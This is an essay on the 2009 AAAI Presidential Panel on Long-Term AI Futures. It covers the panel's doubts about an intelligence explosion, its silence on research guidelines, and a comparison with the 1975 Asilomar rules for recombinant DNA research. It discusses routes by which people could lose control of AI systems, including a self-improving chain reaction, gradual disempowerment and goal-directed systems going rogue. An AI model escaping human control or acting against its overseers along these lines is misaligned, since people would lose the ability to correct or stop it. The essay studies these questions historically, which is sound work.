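# The 2009 AAAI panel's debate on loss of control and research guidelines for AI

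## The panel, its subgroup and the question it was given

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a 2008–09 study in which 25 researchers considered where artificial intelligence might lead and what their field should do about it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the oldest scientific society for AI researchers, sponsored the study. One of the panel's three subgroups considered whether AI researchers should adopt rules for their own work because they might one day lose control of what they build, a question they had largely left to outsiders. Biologists had faced a similar question in 1975, when they agreed safety rules for genetic research at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The AI panel met at the same site.

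### Loss of control, intelligence explosion, singularity

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The panel's co-chairs used the phrase in 2009 without defining it. One of them, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, came closer to a definition in *Reflections and Framing* (2014). The paper describes speculation that people could lose control through the rise of "superintelligences", machines that exceed human ability and do not act in accordance with human wishes. It mentions two routes to that outcome, a slow and "insidious" course of refinement and a much faster evolution. If the slow route is possible, even someone who doubts that machines will make a sudden leap has a reason to ask about control.

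The fast route goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, who proposed the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) reproduced the key passage when the panel made the news. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

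David McAllester, the computer scientist who chaired the subgroup on control, called this process an "AI Chain Reaction" in a conversation that Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity*. In such a reaction, a computer bootstraps itself into a better version and then repeats the step. Neither description specifies how fast or how far the process would run. A reader commented on Fortnow's post that an endlessly increasing sequence can still approach a finite limit, so machines might keep improving their successors without ever passing some ceiling.

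The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for the moment when people create smarter-than-human machines and change becomes too fast to foresee. When asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, he replied, "Yes, but only briefly", according to The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence*. Good described a mechanism and Vinge a turning point in history that the mechanism might bring about, but journalists in 2009 did not distinguish between the two. *Smart machines*, Campbell's (2009) article for New Scientist, explained the singularity as a runaway chain reaction of machines building ever-better machines, which is the mechanism Good described.

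By 2008 these ideas had reached a large audience. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote hopefully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he expected machine intelligence to merge with human bodies and brains. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had taken the opposite view in 2000 and called for worldwide restrictions on such technologies. Most people probably got these ideas from films. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Bill Hibbard named *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as the films that gave the public its frightening picture of AI.

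Horvitz acknowledged that this public mood had prompted him. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), by John Markoff, he said the field would eventually have had to make some statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" (vocal technology enthusiasts) and of people worried about intelligent machines. He also compared some technologists' hopes to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) gave a similar explanation. They wrote that some panellists believed the urgency came from non-experts, and they cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it. They also gave other reasons for taking stock. Companies were fielding AI applications faster, people were relying more on automation, and ready-made toolkits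 were giving sophisticated methods to developers outside research. No laboratory result had prompted the panel, and nobody had halted any experiments.

### Who sat on the panel

Horvitz commissioned the study as AAAI's president and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He framed the question and, with Selman, wrote up the answer. David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz chaired the subgroups. AAAI lists the remaining 20 members as Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman.

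Accounts of the panel's membership differ a little. Campbell described a group of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars. Horvitz and Selman called the members computer scientists and leading AI researchers, which fits the names better. The members whose work extended furthest beyond the technical core were Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Rissland, who worked on legal reasoning by computer. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on building moral decision-making into machines, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community was at the Asilomar meeting. This was a gap because the panel's brief included rules of behaviour for autonomous systems, and those researchers specialised in such rules.

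AAAI divided the work among three focus groups:

- "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", under McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, dealt with long-term fears about AI and with what researchers might do about them.
- "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", under Tambe, of the University of Southern California, dealt with nearer developments such as threats to privacy and criminal uses of AI.
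- "Ethical and Legal Challenges", under Waltz, of Columbia University, dealt with matters such as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen things.

### The terms of reference

AAAI still publishes the panel's terms of reference in full. They are evidently the original ones, because the author of *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* copied the same text from the society's website on 8 August 2009. (The version on Horvitz's own page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, has lost most of its wording and acquired a stray sentence about coronavirus vaccines.)

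The panel's brief was to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, including machines that reach or surpass human ability, and the social disruption that might follow. The brief also covered socioeconomic, legal and ethical issues, changes in how people relate to computers, and what the field could do in advance, through "preparatory analysis, practices, or machinery", to improve the long-term outcome.

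The panel's broad charge included two requests on the subgroup's subject. The first was to review and respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", with Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, popular films and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics as background. The panel's report was to separate myth from "potential realities". The second request was to consider the value of research guidelines and of policies that might "constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

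Research guidelines are rules that a scientific community adopts for its members about which work to do, how to do it and what precautions to take. A policy that constrains a machine's behaviour is something engineers build into the machine, as Asimov imagined. A field could build many such policies into its machines and still leave its members free to study whatever they liked.

The wording also separates whether guidelines are worthwhile from whether the fears are justified. The remedies were to "address concerns", and nothing in the text limits them to concerns that the panel had found valid. Guidelines could in principle be worth having as reassurance even if the danger was remote. Horvitz seems to have been open to this reasoning, since he wrote in 2014 that anxieties about lost control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". A panel could also think the danger real and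 still judge that no rule written in 2009 would reduce it. The panel was broadly sceptical about runaway machines, but that did not by itself settle whether guidelines were worthwhile.

It is less clear whether Horvitz meant the answers for the public as well as the field, but he probably did. Grosz and Stone (2018), who were both panel members, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that he had intended "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI". But the co-chairs wanted a report that both scientists and the public could digest, and the terms of reference dwell on public anxiety.

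### From the first calls to the interim report

The members began meeting by phone and teleconference in mid-2008, according to Campbell, and Horvitz and Selman mention several months of discussion by email and phone before anyone met in person. AAAI dates the Asilomar meeting to 21–22 February 2009, whereas The New York Times gave 25 February. AAAI's date is almost certainly right, because Campbell wrote that the members met for a weekend, and 21 February was a Saturday while the 25th was a Wednesday. The caption of AAAI's photograph of the attendees lists 19 people. The six members not listed are Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone, so Grosz and Stone, who later wrote about the panel, may have known about the Asilomar discussion only second-hand.

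The meeting was private, and members first presented their findings to colleagues on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The hour-long session had to cover all three subgroups. The conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz as speakers. That list includes two of the three subgroup chairs but not McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control and guidelines.

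Press coverage came within two weeks. The New York Times published Markoff's article online on 25 July and on the front page that Sunday, and New Scientist followed on 27 July. In his second paragraph, Markoff described the scientists as weighing limits on research that could lead people to lose control of computer systems, which made research guidelines sound like the panel's main concern. He also wrote that a report would follow later that year. In August the co-chairs issued a short interim report, in which they noted that the final report "has not yet been issued".

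The final report seems never to have appeared. Springer reprinted the interim report in 2012 as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, with replies by Vinge and the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel. The abstract of that chapter, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, still mentions a forthcoming final report, but this is weak evidence because the publisher may have reused an old abstract. Stronger evidence is that Grosz and Stone sent readers to AAAI's web page for the panel's findings in 2018 and cited no other report. In 2026 that page still offered only the co-chairs' report, the slides from the Pasadena briefing and a link to the newspaper article.

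### What survives, and what is missing

The panel's own papers consist of the terms of reference, the interim report and the briefing slides, which Microsoft Research also catalogues as Horvitz and Selman's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features*. There are also the interviews of July 2009 and some later recollections by members, in Horvitz's 2014 memo and in slides by Grosz, Selman and Horvitz.

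These sources contain surprisingly little about research guidelines. AAAI included the word "Guidelines" in the subgroup's name, as did IJCAI's programme, but the interim report shortened the heading to "Pace, Concerns, Control", and the four paragraphs beneath it contain no verdict on rules for researchers. They do mention principles for the behaviour of autonomous systems, the other remedy in the terms of reference. Grosz, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also used the shorter name when she listed the subgroups for a conference audience in 2015. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included "Research guidelines, relevance of containment" among the panel's longer-term findings. Containment is the use of physical or technical barriers to keep a dangerous experiment from affecting the outside world. This entry is good evidence that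 members discussed guidelines, but it doesn't show what they decided. Perhaps they could not agree, or perhaps the co-chairs were saving the matter for the final report.

No transcript of the Asilomar meeting or record of a vote has come to light. The closest thing to a count is Campbell's report that members "unanimously agreed" that human-level AI is possible in principle. Otherwise, readers can judge the strength of opinion only from the co-chairs' wording, such as "overall skeptical", "a shared sense" and "some panelists". In the paragraphs on control, Horvitz and Selman attribute views variously to "the focus group", "the panel of experts" and "the group", so readers cannot tell whether the doubts about runaway AI began with McAllester's subgroup or with all 25 members.

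There is also no public list of who served under McAllester in the subgroup. Dietterich and Mitchell, whom reporters quoted on the singularity and the future of AI, spoke as panel members, and the surviving papers do not place either of them in the subgroup.

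## Why most panellists doubted an intelligence explosion and loss of control

Most panellists thought runaway AI unlikely, but the panel never published a full argument for that view. Readers have to piece it together from Campbell's article on the Pasadena briefing and from AAAI's interim report, which together suggest this reasoning:

- Human-level AI is possible in principle.
- Nobody knows when it will arrive. Members' estimates ran from 20 to 1,000 years.
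- No existing project could lead to a system that improves itself.
- An intelligence explosion is therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future.
- Large-scale loss of control is therefore unlikely too.

According to Campbell, the members doubted an intelligence explosion because the field lacked suitable projects. It is an inference that this doubt also led them to doubt a loss of control. Horvitz and Selman listed the explosion, the singularity and "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" in a single sentence as things the members doubted, but did not say whether one doubt was based on another.

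### Possible in principle, at an unknown date

The members agreed that human-level AI is possible. Bill Hibbard summarised the usual reason for thinking so in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, his 2010 response to the panel and other optimists. He argued that neuroscience has made it clear that minds have a physical basis, and that technology can do anything physically possible.

Human-level AI would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, however, because a machine as clever as a person might be no better than a person at AI research. One AI researcher, answering an online questionnaire anonymously, pointed out that many people had worked on AI for a long time without building a machine equal to one human. One reply is that engineers can copy a machine and run it faster, which they can't do with a person. The surviving papers don't show whether the panel discussed either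 point.

The estimates of the date are harder to use. The blog post *artificial intelligence update 28* (2009) reported the full range, from 20 to 1,000 years, but its author had read far more predictions of 20 years than of 1,000. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarizes a survey at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, which asked when AI would pass a Turing test by convincing a human judge in conversation that it is a person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Attendees presumably thought the goal was within reach, so early dates are no surprise, but the panel's shortest estimate, 2029, falls within the same period.

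Members' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, which mostly shows that they did not know. A thousand-year estimate was reason enough to dismiss a near-term intelligence explosion, but a member who expected human-level AI in 20 years needed a different reason.

### No project that could improve itself

The other reason for doubt was the state of AI research. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". According to The New York Times, the members agreed that they were a long way from building anything like Hal, the computer that takes over a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet.

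In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled a general sentiment that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He added that the warnings had come from outside AI and that members found them too alarmist. The warnings' origin may help explain why the panel did not answer them in more detail, though outsiders' warnings can still be correct.

Current projects are a guide only to the near future, because self-improving machines may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Itamar Arel made this objection in his reply to AAAI's interim report, which he read as a reflection of the field's disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the "not so distant future" and considered brain-inspired methods such as deep learning promising. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how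 long people would have before they could no longer control its development. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

Arel was right that the premise was weak, but "dismissing" is too strong a word for the panel's response. Members accepted that human-level AI was possible, and some asked for more research on a possible intelligence explosion. They may also have shared his view about breakthroughs. Grosz told a conference audience in 2015 that the panel's findings had included "technical surprises that might lead to jump in capabilities", and she too gave deep learning as the example. Hindsight may have influenced her account, because the interim report contains no such warning.

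### Impossible, unlikely or unlikely soon

No panellist is on record as calling an intelligence explosion impossible. Some recommended work to define the term better and to distinguish classes of "accelerating intelligences", so that researchers could judge how likely and how risky each would be. This suggests that they did not think the idea incoherent. It also weakens the panel's verdict, since it is hard to put a low probability on something that still needs defining.

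Horvitz and Selman wrote of the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" without giving a date, which, taken literally, means that an explosion was unlikely at any time. But slow progress and a lack of suitable projects are reasons to think it unlikely soon, which is also how Campbell reported the members' view. The documents therefore support "unlikely soon" as the panel's reasoned position. Defending the claim that an explosion was unlikely at any time would have required an argument about what happens after machines reach human level, and the surviving record contains none.

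Later surveys asked that question directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked respondents about an intelligence explosion, supposing that machines had already reached a high level of ability across human work. The median respondent put the chance that the argument for one is broadly correct at "41–60%". The median estimate for the chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of machines reaching that level and 80% within thirty. These answers had hardly changed since 2016. A person could share the panel's view that human-level AI was distant and still think an explosion about as likely as not once it arrived.

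The panel's doubts may also partly reflect its membership. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. In Pasadena, all six speakers on IJCAI's programme, not counting the two moderators, came from universities. The comparison is loose, because the kind of company whose researchers were interviewed in 2025 hardly existed in 2009.

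### Losing control without an explosion

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "no explosion" to "no loss of control". The panel's recorded reasons do not address the slow route to loss of control that Horvitz mentioned in 2014. That route would unfold through gradual progress and does not require a project that could improve itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Machines become more competitive than people at work, decision-making, art and even companionship, and institutions gradually switch to them. The institutions then depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. For instance, a state that raises most of its revenue by taxing AI profits no longer needs its citizens' earnings. This could happen even if no machine sought power and every system did what its designers intended, because the trouble comes from the systems'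 combined effect.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption, and says that in one of them people hand over decisions without ever challenging the machines. A defender of the panel could build on this criticism, because people who lose control slowly have time to notice and take it back. Whether they would use that time, however, depends on politics and institutions, so it can't be predicted from the pace of AI research alone.

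The panel did notice some factors that could contribute to a loss of control. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a "natural increase of reliance on automation", and the subgroup on shorter-term challenges wanted research on how people and machines can smoothly hand control to each other. But the co-chairs did not connect either point with the fear of losing control, which they discussed mainly as science fiction and futurism.

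These panellists also limited their doubt to "large-scale" loss of control. Smaller failures were already familiar, such as computer worms that their makers could no longer stop. The New York Times listed worms and viruses that "defy extermination" among the technologies that worried the scientists, and said they had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

### Dissent on the panel

David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that had studied the question, was the clearest dissenter. A reader of the interim report emailed him to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale with the public. In a reply later posted online with his permission, McAllester wrote that many people had supported the report's wording. He personally thought that an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades should not be dismissed, and said he was trying his "very hardest to make it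 happen."

That last remark is hard to reconcile with the premise that no project could lead to self-improving machines. If McAllester was already working towards such a machine in 2009, his colleagues either did not count his research or did not expect it to succeed. The remark also shows that he disagreed with them about the odds. He did not dispute the danger, at least in that email, though he sounded as if he would welcome the result.

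He later described another way to lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. In the lecture slides *AI Safety*, McAllester (2024) argued that people will inevitably build AI systems with lasting goals of their own, because companies, armies and political campaigns will do better with such systems in charge. One of these systems could "go rogue" by pursuing a goal in a way that nobody intended, or by doing harm while pursuing a goal that someone had defined too narrowly.

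Horvitz's own view was less settled than the report he co-wrote. In 2011 he told NPR, the American public radio network, that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. Asked whether he therefore thought the singularity was ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings". The two answers are compatible, because engineers might eventually build a system that could not evolve on its own.

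Horvitz's 2016 slides list "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's longer-term findings, so by then he was presenting disagreement as a result of the study. Grosz's 2015 slides also mention differences of opinion about loss of control, but attribute them to the AI community at large. Neither set gives names or numbers. McAllester is the only member known to have objected to the majority view in writing, and "overall" scepticism could have left room for anything from one dissenter to a sizeable minority.

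Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University went into the Asilomar meeting believing that Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". He told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking and made him want to speak out more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collect, but he did not say that he now accepted either man's forecast.

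At least two panellists, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, have since returned to the subject, co-writing *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They evidently consider the possibility worth working through, though co-writing the paper does not show that they expect an explosion.

### The plan to reassure the public

Because of its doubts, the panel suggested that AI researchers tell people and organizations that the radical outcomes were unlikely and share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". It also wanted researchers to explain how AI could improve people's lives and to turn attention to shorter-term problems that someone could act on.

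Researchers had an interest in reassuring the public. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz asked how anxiety about loss of control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down important AI research. This interest does not make the reassurance false, but it gave the public good reason to ask for the argument behind it.

The panel never published an argument for its doubts about an intelligence explosion and loss of control. Readers who looked for one complained online that they could find nothing, and their complaint was fair. In the interim report's paragraphs on control, the co-chairs stated the members' doubts without defending them. Their remark about disappointing progress appears later, where they explain why AI researchers faced less urgency than the biologists of 1975. The final report might have supplied the missing argument.

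Six years later, panel member Dietterich (2015) offered a partial rationale in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. He rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which AI researchers handle a kind of "Smartonium" that starts a runaway reaction once enough of it collects in one place. This argument responds well to fears of an accidental explosion, but it doesn't address McAllester's case, because he was trying to start one deliberately.

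Hibbard objected to the panel's reassurance for a different reason. He grouped the panel with Kurzweil as "calming voices", although the panel had opposed Kurzweil's predictions. Hibbard expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born, but he conceded that "we may not have to fear humans losing control of machines". He worried instead that the machines would serve some people at the expense of others. He foresaw mass unemployment, surveillance, unstable financial markets and robot armies that keep dictators in power. He feared that, in the longer run, the rich would buy greater intelligence, use it to become richer still and leave everyone else with fewer legal rights. He wanted more public concern about these dangers and called for regulations, treaties and a public debate.

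Vernor Vinge, whose idea of a singularity the panel doubted, was the least troubled of the three. In his reply, he agreed with the panel that AI research is only part of a much larger human undertaking and that better tools for collaboration matter. He considered those tools the most important means of securing a good outcome. He did not list the low likelihood of a singularity among his points of agreement, but he saw no need to "cry in the wilderness for help", because he expected more and more people to join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

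Later writers have sometimes made the panel sound more dismissive than it was. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) presents it as an example of scepticism about AI risk, a term that includes doubts about whether safety research is worth the resources. The paper's quotation from the interim report ends just before the sentence in which the co-chairs recorded "a shared sense" that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

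## Whether the 1975 guidelines for genetic research were a model for AI

Like the AI panel, the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had no proof of the danger they were discussing. They still agreed on precautions within four days, and the main US funder of medical research made a stricter version binding the next year. They succeeded under conditions that mostly did not exist in AI in 2009.

### From the 1974 letter to binding rules

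In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues made a recombinant DNA molecule using DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. The next step was to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg put that step on hold after talking to colleagues. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of the episode as a precedent for AI safety, the worry spread in 1973, when Herbert Boyer presented a method that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the same meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

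The committee replied in July 1974 with an open letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not already carry;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

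*E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the committee feared that new genes could spread widely among people, animals and plants. Its members admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a moratorium would delay worthwhile research. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

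The meeting took place at Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975. Of the 155 participants, 21 came from the press and the rest from research, government and industry. They had to decide whether to end the moratorium. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants argued over each section and voted by a show of hands. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, says the recommendations were accepted almost unanimously. Grace adds that the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they did not expect agreement. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the statement.

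The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment and identifies experiments to defer.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
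| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets | DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it | DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria | Extending antibiotic resistance in the more virulent human pathogens |
| Too dangerous for now | None considered adequate | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins |

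Besides using physical barriers, biologists could weaken the bacteria so that they would not survive outside the laboratory. The participants expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They called their first estimates of risk intuitive. They wanted the strictest precautions at the start and expected to revise them as evidence came in.

On 23 June 1976, NIH replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter guidelines (NIH, 1976). Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each permitted experiment with *E. coli* received two ratings, one for physical containment (P1 to P4) and one for biological containment (EK1 to EK3). Weakened strains could qualify for EK2 only if laboratory tests showed they were safe enough, and EK3 also required tests in animals. The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone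 with an NIH grant or contract. Other federal agencies later required them for research they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Grace found that companies followed them voluntarily.

Nobody knows how well the rules would have worked against a serious danger, because recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. The episode is good evidence that scientists can agree to restrain themselves and keep to the agreement, but much weaker evidence that their restraint can prevent a disaster.

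### The co-chairs' comparison with 1975

In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolism as the site of the biologists' 1975 meeting. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally crisp report. "However, the symbolism stops there", they added. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with fast-moving developments during a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

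The co-chairs may have been correcting an impression left by The New York Times, which had reported a month earlier that the group "purposefully evoked" the 1975 meeting. But Selman himself later described the AI meeting as modelled on that one, so the co-chairs may have thought more about the biologists when they planned the meeting than when they wrote it up.

The lack of a moratorium is a poor argument against guidelines, because biologists had no moratorium either until Berg's committee asked for one. It does help explain why the two meetings ended differently. The biologists had put important experiments on hold and could resume them once they agreed on precautions. AI researchers could continue their work without anyone's permission, so guidelines offered them little except a way to reassure the public.

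### Where AI differed

The co-chairs were right about urgency, at least for an intelligence explosion. In 1974 several laboratories were already planning the kind of experiment that worried Berg's committee. David Baltimore, a conference organiser, later said that participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and Grace found no sign that they had prepared for any risk 15 years off. The panel's shortest estimate for human-level AI was 20 years, so the biologists set no precedent for writing rules that far in advance. But some other AI hazards were much closer. The panellists agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would, so a lack of urgency was no reason to reject guidelines on weapons.

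Deciding which research the guidelines should cover was also harder in AI. A biologist could usually tell from the plan of an experiment whether the 1974 request applied to it. The source of the DNA gave a rough indication of risk even when nobody could calculate it. AI researchers had no such indicator for loss of control. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it could do once it existed, which would not help anyone recognise a dangerous project beforehand. A rule against programs that improve themselves might have covered ordinary machine learning, in which programs get better with experience, and still missed a new method that could lead to loss of control.

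Selman thought that AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the techniques behind them would be much harder. Face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars and trading systems also need to act autonomously. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a later attempt to restrict only some general-purpose AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Researchers in 2009 had no comparable system to use as a threshold.

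Horvitz seems to have thought AI could borrow at least one of the biologists' precautions. The New York Times reported, apparently from its interview with him, that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory. This could have suited a single recognisable experiment, such as a program that rewrites itself on a computer with no outside connection. It would not have suited much of the AI that companies were already putting into products, which had to deal with the outside world. NIH, by contrast, had been able to forbid the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA.

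In his later comparison, Selman said that the experiments of 1975 had posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, and that containment had done much to address them. For AI, he thought building safeguards into the systems was more promising. Engineers might prove that a program's behaviour will stay within certain limits, or add a separate module that monitors it as it runs. These safeguards are more like the biologists' weakened bacteria than their airlocks, because the protection is part of the thing that might escape. But biologists could test a weakened strain against a fixed standard, while Selman acknowledged that AI systems are difficult to verify when they meet new or unpredictable environments.

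The biologists also belonged to a smaller field. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects this made a voluntary consensus easier. NIH paid for most of their research and could make the rules a condition of funding. AI was spreading to developers outside the research community, and AAAI had no control over their funding.

But biologists observed the 1974 moratorium before NIH had made anything compulsory, so funding was not the only reason they complied. They did so partly because some of the most respected people in the field had asked them to. In AI, most of the warnings came from outsiders, and the chair of the panel's subgroup on control was trying to start a chain reaction.

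The most serious obstacle was the lack of identifiable experiments and usable containment, because researchers cannot follow a guideline unless they know which work it covers and what precautions to take. The other obstacles were less serious because a distant hazard can become urgent and a government can find ways to enforce rules on a large field.

### What the panel decided about guidelines

Neither the interim report, which dropped the word "guidelines" from the subgroup's name, nor Horvitz's 2016 slides recommend or reject research guidelines. The slides list guidelines and containment only as a topic, whereas the entry just above begins "Need to study", which makes clear what the panel wanted.

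Most panellists probably thought guidelines premature. The co-chairs contrasted AI's gradual progress with the urgency of 1975, Selman remembered a general feeling that action was not urgent, and the panel recommended research and public outreach. The conclusion about guidelines is an inference, however, and the reported majority view was a different one, that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. A panellist could doubt an explosion and still want guidelines on autonomous weapons, or expect one and oppose any rule that might delay it.

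Disagreement among the members could also explain the co-chairs' silence. The panel's only other statement of its findings from 2009 is the set of slides that Horvitz and Selman prepared for the Pasadena briefing, so those slides are the place to look for a verdict from the panel.

### Research in place of rules

To reduce the chance of unexpected behaviour, the panel favoured more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verifying a system's behaviour means showing, by proof or systematic testing, that it will stay within set limits. Such methods would also help to prevent ordinary failures, so they would be useful even if an intelligence explosion never happened. That may be why the idea had broad support on a panel that disagreed about the larger danger. Horvitz's 2016 slides give a fuller list of what needed study: "specification,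 robustness, control of behavior". Specification means stating exactly what a system should do, and robustness means that it keeps working properly in unfamiliar conditions.

Some panellists wanted clearer definitions of an intelligence explosion. Guidelines lacked a way to recognise which research called for precautions, and such definitions might also have provided one.

The panel was willing to recommend action without evidence of harm. The co-chairs knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used advances in AI maliciously, but the members still thought it wise to invest in defensive research. Their caution seems to have been a reluctance to restrict research, since they readily proposed new work on dangers that had not yet appeared.

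The biologists had asked for both research and rules. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg's committee asked NIH to run experiments on the hazards and to devise guidelines, while scientists held off the riskiest work. Participants at the 1975 conference also asked for more research, because little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world. The AI panel recommended only research. That was reasonable when nobody could say which AI experiments to stop, but its recommendation was much less specific than the biologists'. Berg's committee had told the director of NIH what to set up, whereas the AI panel's co-chairs addressed AI scientists in general and named nobody to pay for the research or check that it happened.

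### Leaving the decision to experts

Even if a field could copy the 1975 model, it might have good reason not to. Blue and Hogan argue that the model lets the people who develop a technology define its risks and leaves the public to accept their judgement. They mainly criticise a set of AI principles drawn up at Asilomar in 2017, but they trace the fault to the 1975 conference. Its organisers invited mostly scientists with an interest in the research, and they kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Grace also reports that Berg, Watson and the conference organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be.

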